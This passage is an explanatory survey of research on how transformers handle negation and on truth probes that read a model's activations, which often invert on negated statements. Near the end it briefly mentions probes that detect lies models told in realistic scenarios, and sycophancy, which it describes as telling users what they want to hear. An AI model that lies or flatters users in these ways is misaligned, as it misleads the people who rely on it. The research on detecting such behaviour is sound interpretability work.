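A stack of negations has only one operator at each level. In general, "and", "or" and "not" can apply to each other's results to any depth, and evaluating such formulas may be beyond a single pass altogether. The argument uses circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problems matter here, and in both the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input:

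- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input length.
- TC⁰ allows only a constant depth, but its gates can take any number of inputs, and some of them output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating a formula, given the truth values of its smallest parts, is complete for NC¹. This means that the problem is in NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into it with little computation.

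In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers are in TC⁰ if the number of bits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They see this limit as a consequence of parallelism. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which makes training at a huge scale practical but leaves only a fixed number of sequential steps. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

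If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of this kind can evaluate formulas of every size in one pass. This limit is separate from the difficulty of learning parity, because parity is in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody had proved it when Hahn wrote. Several other long-standing questions in complexity theory have since been settled. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). ECCC's list of new papers, *All reports in year 2026* (2026), includes a proof that NL = UL, which concerns computing with little memory. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that question still appears to be open.

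It is also hard to prove directly that soft-attention transformers can't evaluate all formulas. Hahn observed that such a proof would separate NC¹ from a version of TC⁰.

The limit may hardly matter for ordinary sentences. It doesn't apply to formulas with a fixed maximum depth, and Hahn suggests that language uses nesting only in restricted ways, perhaps because people also struggle with deeply embedded sentences.

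### Writing down intermediate steps

A model that writes before it answers can use more than one pass. Each new token takes another pass, which can use everything written so far, so the number of successive steps can grow with the problem. For the prefixes "false, true, false, false, true", the model could write whether the number of negations so far is odd or even: "odd, odd, even, odd, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and the next prefix. In symbols, tᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ₋₁, where xᵢ is 1 if prefix i is "false", tᵢ is 1 if the number of negations so far is odd, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

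Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each such step stays below a fixed bound at any input length. When they trained a transformer to write the running results, its brittleness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. The same approach works for nested formulas. The model can evaluate an innermost part, write down its truth value and continue with the shorter formula, so each pass computes only a shallow operator.

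These experiments used small transformers trained on strings of bits. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many stacked negations a large language model can handle without writing out intermediate steps.

The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on prompts with a single "not". A transformer can reverse one truth value with one or two units, so the cause has to lie in what those models learned rather than in depth or sensitivity.

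## Truth probes and their failure on negated statements

A model that answers a negated prompt incorrectly may still represent the correct truth value internally. Truth probes look for that value in the model's activations instead of its output, and negation has become the standard test for them. If a probe detects truth, its classification should flip when "not" is added to a statement, whereas the classification from a probe that detects the topic, or how well the words go together, need not change. The labels for this test are easy to produce, because if "Paris is in France" is true, then "Paris is not in France" is false.

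### Probes trained without "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe, a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal vectors. Its training data came from 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, the researchers filled in sentences from a table and made false ones by taking a value from another row, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

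The researchers trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning what true statements about one topic look like. At the best of the five layers they tried, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT-6.7b itself scored about 54% when prompted with a few solved examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probe fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels.

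These statements contained very few negations. In the paper, the probe correctly rated two negated sentences from outside the dataset, "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" and "Humans don't need water", as very likely false. But a probe that rated every negated sentence as false would have done equally well on them.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran the missing test of probes on negated statements. They trained the same kind of probe on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer Meta model, and kept the best of ten for each dataset and layer. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, producing sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

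| Tested on | Trained on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative statements, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative statements, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative statements, all topics, and negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Affirmative statements, other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
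| Negated company statements | Affirmative statements, other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated company statements | Affirmative statements, all topics, and negated scientific facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Even with the larger training set, the probes classified only 53% to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly. That set included the affirmative version of every test statement, with its label, and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that goes along with truth in simple affirmative sentences, rather than a representation of truth. They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that this would solve the general problem, because any set of statements that people can label with confidence will have other features in common. For example, its true statements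 may all be commonly believed or easy to check online.

### Why below chance is worse than chance

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than one of 50%. When half of the statements are true, a probe that guesses at random or always answers "false" gets about 50%. A probe that scores 37% answers "true" more often for false statements than for true ones, so its output carries information about truth, but with the wrong sign. Reversing every answer would raise its accuracy to 63%.

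Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes the same point with signal detection theory, which treats a judge's general preference for one answer separately from its ability to tell two kinds of cases apart. That preference shifts every score equally, so it can't make false statements score as truer than true ones.

This narrows down what the probes on LLaMA 30b had learned. One candidate that Levinstein and Herrmann list is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%. Another candidate is the truth of the statement with "not" removed. A probe that detected this as accurately as it classified affirmative statements would get only 17% to 19% of the negated scientific facts right. The actual scores lie between these figures, so the probes may have learned a mixture of the two. The evidence of inversion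 is much weaker for companies, where ignoring "not" would give 23% to 28% and the probes scored 43% to 56%.

Newer models give a clearer case. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open-weight models, and applied it to negated ones. He used the base versions, which have not been trained as assistants. The probe's sensitivity scores on negated statements were −1.28 and −1.43, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards. Probes trained on negated statements, however, separated true from false ones perfectly, so both models had the information, but not in the form the first probe was trained to detect. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and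 Boaz Nadler had already attributed such inversions to a direction along which true and false statements swap places when negated.

### A loss built from negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already used negation in a different way, as a replacement for labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a probe whose outputs for a statement and its negation fit together. It starts from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds the answer "Yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "No" to make another, x⁻. The model processes both texts, and the probe turns each resulting vector into a probability p that the text is true. Training then minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

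L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone, because a probe could minimize it by giving 0 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
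|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

One of the two texts ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To stop the probe from using this difference, Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after correcting for their preference for one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The pairs mostly ended in "Yes" and "No" or in labels like "positive" and "negative", so these results provide little evidence about sentences with "not".

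The loss also doesn't determine which verdict means "true". If the two probabilities add up to 1, replacing each p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They point out that "and" could settle this in principle. If two statements get opposite verdicts, one of them is false, so their conjunction is also false, and whichever verdict the conjunction gets must mean "false".

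Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on pairs that did contain "not", using the statements about science and companies and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013 for those they report in detail, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones at the last layer, and 0.99 and 0.01 at layer 56. The probes had learned to detect negation, which minimizes the loss because 1 and 0 add up to 1.

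Subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this, and it does for a probe that only takes a weighted sum, because the sum then has the same average for both groups. But the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann report in detail had a hidden layer, which lets them separate groups that have the same average. They say the other designs they tried gave similar results. At layer 52, the probe found some feature other than negation, and its accuracy was still 50%.

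### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

A CCS probe is trained to give a statement and its negation outputs that add up to about 1, so finding that they do is not evidence that the model itself treats the two as opposites. A search through enough directions might find one with this property even in a model that never connects a statement with its negation.

Such a probe may not even have found truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and define the probe by

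p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Suppose the feature is that the question mentions France. The probe gives "Is Tokyo in France? Yes" a probability of 1 and "Is Tokyo in France? No" a probability of 0. For "Is Tokyo in Japan?", it gives "No" the higher probability, so it gets both questions wrong even though its loss is zero.

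A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of verdicts at the same loss by replacing each of its two outputs p with 1 − p on selected questions. This requires the confidence loss to treat 0 and 1 alike, as it does in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that they can take a simple form or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", added at random. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while a substantial number of the trained probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When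 the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly learned to predict her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

The consistency loss may contribute little even when CCS works. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two vectors in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It averaged 70.1% accuracy without either term of the loss, about one point less than CCS. Most of the success therefore seems to come from comparing the two texts, whose largest remaining difference is often which one is true.

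A better test of the model uses statements on which the probe's training imposed no consistency. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the CCS probe but measures whether it stays consistent when the same content appears in statements of opposite polarity. A stricter test is to train a probe only on affirmative statements and test it on negated ones. Its training data never includes "not", so it can't have learned to reverse truth values. If it classifies negated statements correctly, the model must have reversed the truth value before the layer where the probe reads it.

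### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this stricter test on eight Llama models. They rejected Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation and argued that the probes had failed because weaker models don't represent truth in the same way for affirmative and negated statements. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's design, on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

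For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes transferred on none of the six topics. They transferred on four for the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Since the same methods failed on one model and succeeded on another, Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency comes from the model.

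They also checked whether the probes could be creating a truth direction that the model lacks. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On held-out statements, these probes had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, whereas all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned, but this could be truth or just which words belong together. The check also doesn't involve negation.

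The evidence for transfer is weaker than the topic counts suggest, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that standard, two of the four probes on the random network would have passed. If each topic were a coin toss, a model would pass at least four of six about a third of the time. It would pass all six only once in 64 tries, and fail all six just as rarely. Chance alone also wouldn't explain why the larger and newer models did better. So the trend is probably real, but the counts don't show how well the probes separated true from false negated statements in any one model. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a probe could rank negated statements correctly and still call all of them false.

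Laubrock's probes identified the truth of negated statements perfectly once they had trained on such statements, so OLMo 2 and Apertus had the information but lacked a shared format for affirmative and negated statements. In some newer models, a single direction works for both. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, fitted one to affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish–English translations in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on each type of statement separately. By contrast, probes trained on both types in LLaMA 30b had reached at best 63% accuracy on negated statements, although they had to apply what they learned about negation to a new topic.

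Whether a probe transfers depends on the layer as well as on the model's capability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with statements about cities. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

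Bao and colleagues used only one layer per model, chosen by how clearly it separated true and false statements. In Llama-2-7B, only the translation statements showed a clear peak in separation, so the failure on all six topics may partly reflect the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues didn't test any Llama 2 model, so their results don't settle this. The choice of layer can't explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann found inverted results in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b.

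The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are what we would expect if the model first computes whether Paris is in France and then applies "not". A probe on layers 4 to 10 would then read the truth value of the statement without "not", which is the right answer for affirmative statements and the wrong one for negated ones. By the middle layers, the model would have reversed the value for negated statements.

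## The geometry of truth and negation across layers

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already found a similar reversal in an older model, LLaMA-2-13B. It took statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and the same statements with "not", and looked in different layers for the axis that separates true from false. In early layers, the axes for affirmative and negated statements point in opposite directions, so true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones. Around layer 12, the axes are roughly at right angles. In later layers they line up, and one direction separates true from false for both kinds of statement.

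### Where the model summarizes a statement

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which vectors to study. They gave the model two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one vector at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing vectors in any of three places moved the answer towards "TRUE". The vectors at the city's name probably encode the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since the logit lens decodes them into words like "true". The third group is at the statement's last word and full stop. They took these vectors to hold a summary of the whole statement, including its truth value.

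The full stop is a convenient place to look for a truth direction because it is the same token in every statement, so any difference there comes from what attention heads have brought to it. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word itself. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a direction could then separate true from false statements slightly better than chance even before the first layer, with an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models.

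Marks and Tegmark examined the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two directions within each simple set of statements, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between sets. Marks and Tegmark compared "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y", using numbers written as words. In the 7B model, the vectors clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two sets, and in the 70B model they separated along a shared direction. The change from opposite to shared directions therefore appears both across the layers of one model and as models get larger.

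### Truth, probable text and close association

A direction that separates true from false statements might instead separate probable from improbable text. Negated statements help distinguish truth from probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish–English translations, the correlation is 0.95 for affirmative statements and −0.89 for negated ones, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the statement false.

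Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to LLaMA-13B. These probes classified affirmative translations accurately but did worse than chance on some other statements, especially where truth and probability are negatively correlated. So the direction that affirmative and negated statements share in later layers can't represent only text probability.

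The control leaves open what the early direction represents. A feature for probable text would also produce the early pattern, in which true and false statements separate in opposite directions depending on whether they are affirmative or negated. Marks and Tegmark suggest a related candidate, "close association", which would reflect the link between "Paris" and "France" whether or not the statement contains "not".

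They explain the three stages with two features. One, f⁺, correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The other, f⁻, correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The axes for the two sets are opposite when only f⁻ is prominent, diverge when both features are, and coincide when only f⁺ is. Training a probe on both sets should then cancel f⁻ and leave f⁺. Consistent with this, adding negated city statements to the training data improved the probes' accuracy on other data, mainly on negated translations.

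### Pushing false statements towards "true"

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the vectors at the end of a false statement, or subtracted them for a true one, and then asked the model whether the statement was true. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, they measured

effect = (D after the change − D before it) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

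For false statements, an effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labeled them true as confidently as it does true statements. For true statements, 1 means that the model labeled them false as confidently as it does false statements. The table gives results for directions found by subtracting one group's average vector from another's, such as the average for false statements from the average for true statements.

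| Direction fitted to | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A standard linear probe fitted to the affirmative city statements classified the test statements about as accurately, but its effects in the 13B model were only 0.13 and 0.19. Directions that separate the same statements about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they influence the answer.

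These results show that the model's answer depends on something along the directions, but they provide little evidence about negation. The test used only affirmative translations, for which truth, close association and probable text nearly coincide. The direction for likely text had a substantial effect even though it predicted truth poorly elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark suggest the 0.95 correlation as a possible reason but leave the question open. A sharper test would shift the representation of a negated statement along each direction. Adding the truth direction to "Paris is not in France" should make the model call the statement true, whereas adding the association direction should make the model more certain that it is false.

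### An equation with two truth directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, gave the pattern an exact form. They model the vector a at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is an average vector, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements in the same way for all statements, while the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P reverses the separation between affirmative and negated statements. The equation has no term for polarity alone, but μ can include its effect if affirmative and negated statements each have their own average.

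For affirmative statements, p is +1 and the equation becomes a = μ + τ(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, it becomes a = μ + τ(t_G − t_P). The two truth directions are therefore

t_A = t_G + t_P for affirmative statements,

t_N = t_G − t_P for negated statements.

Averaging t_A and t_N recovers t_G, which explains why training on both kinds of statement helps. Half their difference is t_P.

Whether a probe transfers depends on the dot product of t_A and t_N. Take a probe that scores each vector, after subtracting μ, by its dot product with t_A. A true negated statement gets the score t_A · t_N, and a false one gets the same score with the opposite sign. Multiplying out gives

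t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The cross terms cancel, so only the two lengths matter. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, we can treat them as the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane:

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | t_A | t_N | t_A · t_N | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | Inverts: true statements score −3, false ones +3 |
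| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | Fails: every statement scores 0 |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 | Transfers: true statements score +3, false ones −3 |

The rows match the three stages Marks and Tegmark saw, in the same order. In practice the vectors also vary for unrelated reasons, so a slightly negative dot product would give an accuracy somewhat below 50%, like the 37% that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored on negated scientific facts.

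The equation also helps explain the interventions. Subtracting the average false vector from the average true one gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative city statements alone, but 2t_G for an equal mixture of affirmative and negated ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the effect was larger without t_P, rising from 0.77 to 0.85 in one direction and from 0.90 to 0.97 in the other. This suggests that the model's answer depended mainly on t_G at the points where Marks and Tegmark intervened.

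### What the polarity-sensitive direction encodes

The product τp has a simple meaning, which the four statements about Paris make visible.

| Statement | Truth value τ | Polarity p | τp | Vector minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

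The value of τp is +1 for both statements about France and −1 for both statements about Japan. It is the truth value of the embedded statement. If we call this value s, then τ = s × p, and the equation becomes

a = μ + (s × p) t_G + s t_P.

This is the arithmetic of the sign-flip network. On this reading, t_P carries an input to negation and t_G carries its output.

Researchers often describe τp as an XOR feature because it is +1 when a statement is either true or negated, but not both. τp is also the truth value of the embedded statement, which is what remains when any negation is removed. Any one of truth, negation and embedded truth is determined by the other two. A model that has looked up whether Paris is in France therefore already has τp for "Paris is not in France", without having combined truth and negation.

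This is only one interpretation of the table, which could also reflect how closely the words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without "not" between them, so association is also high in the first and third rows. Marks and Tegmark made their false city statements by drawing another country at random, and that country is usually both wrong and unrelated to the city, so these data sets can't separate the two interpretations well. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would be a better test, because the words are closely associated but the statement is false (the capital is Canberra).

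The number statements are some evidence against association as a general explanation. "Sixty-one" and "seventy-four" are equally associated in either order, yet in LLaMA-2-13B the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. A feature for "the first number is larger" would produce that pattern. Such a feature would match the truth value of a "larger than" statement, before the model has accounted for the "smaller than" wording. But a cruder feature, such as the size of the first number, could also produce the pattern.

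A third candidate is surface polarity, meaning whether the statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues describe early truth probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, but this can't be literally true. A direction that encoded only polarity would give all affirmative statements one score and all negated statements another, so its AUROC within each group would be 0.5. Their early probes had AUROCs near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, so the probes must have picked up something that differs between "France" and "Japan".

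Models also represent surface polarity. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports individual SAE features for it in three models. A feature in layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B activates on words that mark negation, one in layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B activates on words in negated contexts, and one in layer 10 of Qwen3.5-9B does both. Changing a model's vectors along just one of these features strongly controlled polarity in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The sign-flip algorithm needs both p and s, and these features could supply p.

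### How the balance changes with depth

Poulis and colleagues measured both truth directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share keeps falling in later layers.

If the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to the squares of their lengths. At layer 7, t_P would then be about 1.9 times as long as t_G, close to the first row of the table of lengths, where an affirmative probe inverts. This agrees with the AUROC of about 0 that such probes had on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12 the lengths are equal, as in the second row, and from the middle layers on the probes transfer. The two directions together leave about half of the truth-related variation unexplained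 at layer 7 and a third at layer 12, so the fit is incomplete.

Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in their Llama model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth in language models. This is supported by their other finding that, for simple factual statements, probe directions change sharply in the middle layers but resemble one another in later layers. A study of a single layer could therefore report one truth direction, two directions or a general failure to transfer, depending on the layer.

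This criticism doesn't refute the equation, which allows the lengths to differ from layer to layer, but it does change what the equation means. If t_P encodes the embedded statement's truth value, a transitional stage is to be expected while the model applies "not", because the input needn't remain prominent once the model has the output. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so the falling share of t_P means that later layers either write its opposite or add more along other directions.

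The order of events doesn't prove that the model computes t_G from t_P. It might register an association early and compute the truth value separately. Poulis and colleagues didn't intervene on either direction, but an interchange intervention could settle this. It would replace the component along t_P in "Paris is not in France" at layer 7 with the one from "Paris is in Japan" and leave everything else unchanged. If the model uses the sign-flip algorithm, the component along t_G at layer 16 should change from false to true. If it did so reliably, the model would be computing the truth function of "not" from a stored truth value.

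Vicidomini found the inverted stage halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model with 28 layers. The study used a 2×2 design, with each fact written in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. The results below are from layer 14.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cosine between t_A and t_N | −0.415 |
| AUROC of t_A on affirmative facts left out of the fitting | 0.981 |
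| AUROC of t_A on negated facts left out of the fitting | 0.079 |
| AUROC of t_G on negated facts left out of the fitting | 0.954 |

A cosine is a dot product adjusted for length, so it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. If t_A and t_N are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 means that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G had caught up with t_P after 12 of the 32 layers. The smaller model may therefore take longer to apply "not", or never fully apply it, but the two models come from different families, and Vicidomini chose the smaller model's layer for its performance on affirmative statements. Even at that layer, t_G ranked the negated facts almost perfectly, so information about their truth was already present.

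Vicidomini also recovered t_P without using labels for which statements were negated. The method subtracts the false member of each pair from the true one and finds the direction along which the differences are largest. On a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs at layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. According to the equation, the differences are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. When t_G and t_P are at right angles, the dominant direction in an equal mixture is whichever of the two is longer. The result thus confirms that t_P was still longer at layer 15. In a layer where t_G is longer, the same method should return t_G.

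With affirmative pairs alone, a second dimension did not improve the classifier for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.931 with two dimensions and 0.938 with one. The equation predicts this too, because t_G and t_P always appear as the same sum when p never changes. Researchers who study only affirmative statements therefore can't tell how many truth directions they have found.

### Whether the general truth direction is a single feature

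In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a reader asked whether t_G is an elementary feature or a combination of narrower ones. If it is a combination, it might not generalize to other kinds of statements. For example, language could play the same algebraic role as polarity. Let l be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose that the model encodes truth as τu + τl v, where u and v are two directions. Researchers who tested only English statements would find u + v and call it general. But the truth direction for French statements would be u − v, so a probe trained on English would swap true and false on them if v were longer than u.

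Bürger replied that nobody can rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the material. But t_G transferred from simple statements ending in a full stop to new topics, other kinds of statement and other final punctuation, which is evidence for a general direction. It also transferred to lies that a model told in realistic scenarios. A classifier built on t_G and polarity detected these lies with 95% accuracy, versus 79% for a standard linear probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

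*Social Priors* gives a more recent example of a truth direction that transfers to very different claims. Its direction for statements about cities and translations also worked on copies of Qwen3-32B that the researchers had trained on invented documents about what motivates people who use AI. The direction scored each copy's newly learned claims as truer than the competing ones, and the difference persisted when the researchers negated the claims.

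Truth directions also generalize poorly across some conversational formats. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. Probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when small talk followed the lie. The classifier from *Truth is Universal* failed similarly. Adding a closing request to check the conversation for lies considerably improved transfer between short and long conversations. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less. The probes read only the last position, so some of these failures may occur because the model hadn't carried the truth value to that position, rather than because it represented truth along a different direction.

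Truth directions also depend on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple factual statements became almost perpendicular to those found without these additions. Probes also transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model therefore had some linear information about the truth of the longer statements, in a form that the probe trained on shorter lists missed.

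Background information has an effect similar to that of negation. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions for statements with and without added context, across four models and four data sets. The directions were roughly orthogonal in early layers and converged in the middle layers.

A general direction could exist despite these failures. In the second row of the table of lengths, a probe trained on affirmative statements is useless on negated ones, even though t_G separates true from false in both. Specific directions can also exist when transfer succeeds, as t_P does in the third row. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes more generally that a model's truth directions range from ones that serve many domains to ones that serve a single domain. Probes for factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, which is telling users what they want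 to hear, and probes for sycophancy failed on factual truth. Training on all the domains together still produced a direction that worked across them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had found that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 data sets improved transfer.

A probe trained on many kinds of data may combine several narrow features into a direction that the model never uses as a unit. This matters less for negation than it might seem, because the sign-flip algorithm requires one output for affirmative and negated statements about the same topic, but doesn't require that output to cover sycophancy or counting as well.

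The opposition between "true" and "false" is partly an assumption of the equation. With two equally large groups, the group averages always lie on opposite sides of the overall average, so setting τ to ±1 always fits them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes with more than two classes and found directions for "is true" and "is false" that spanned a plane instead of being exact opposites. If falsehood has its own direction in a model, turning "false" into "true" under "not" would take more than a change of sign.

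Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that each control a model's answer. A cone consists of all the sums

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero,

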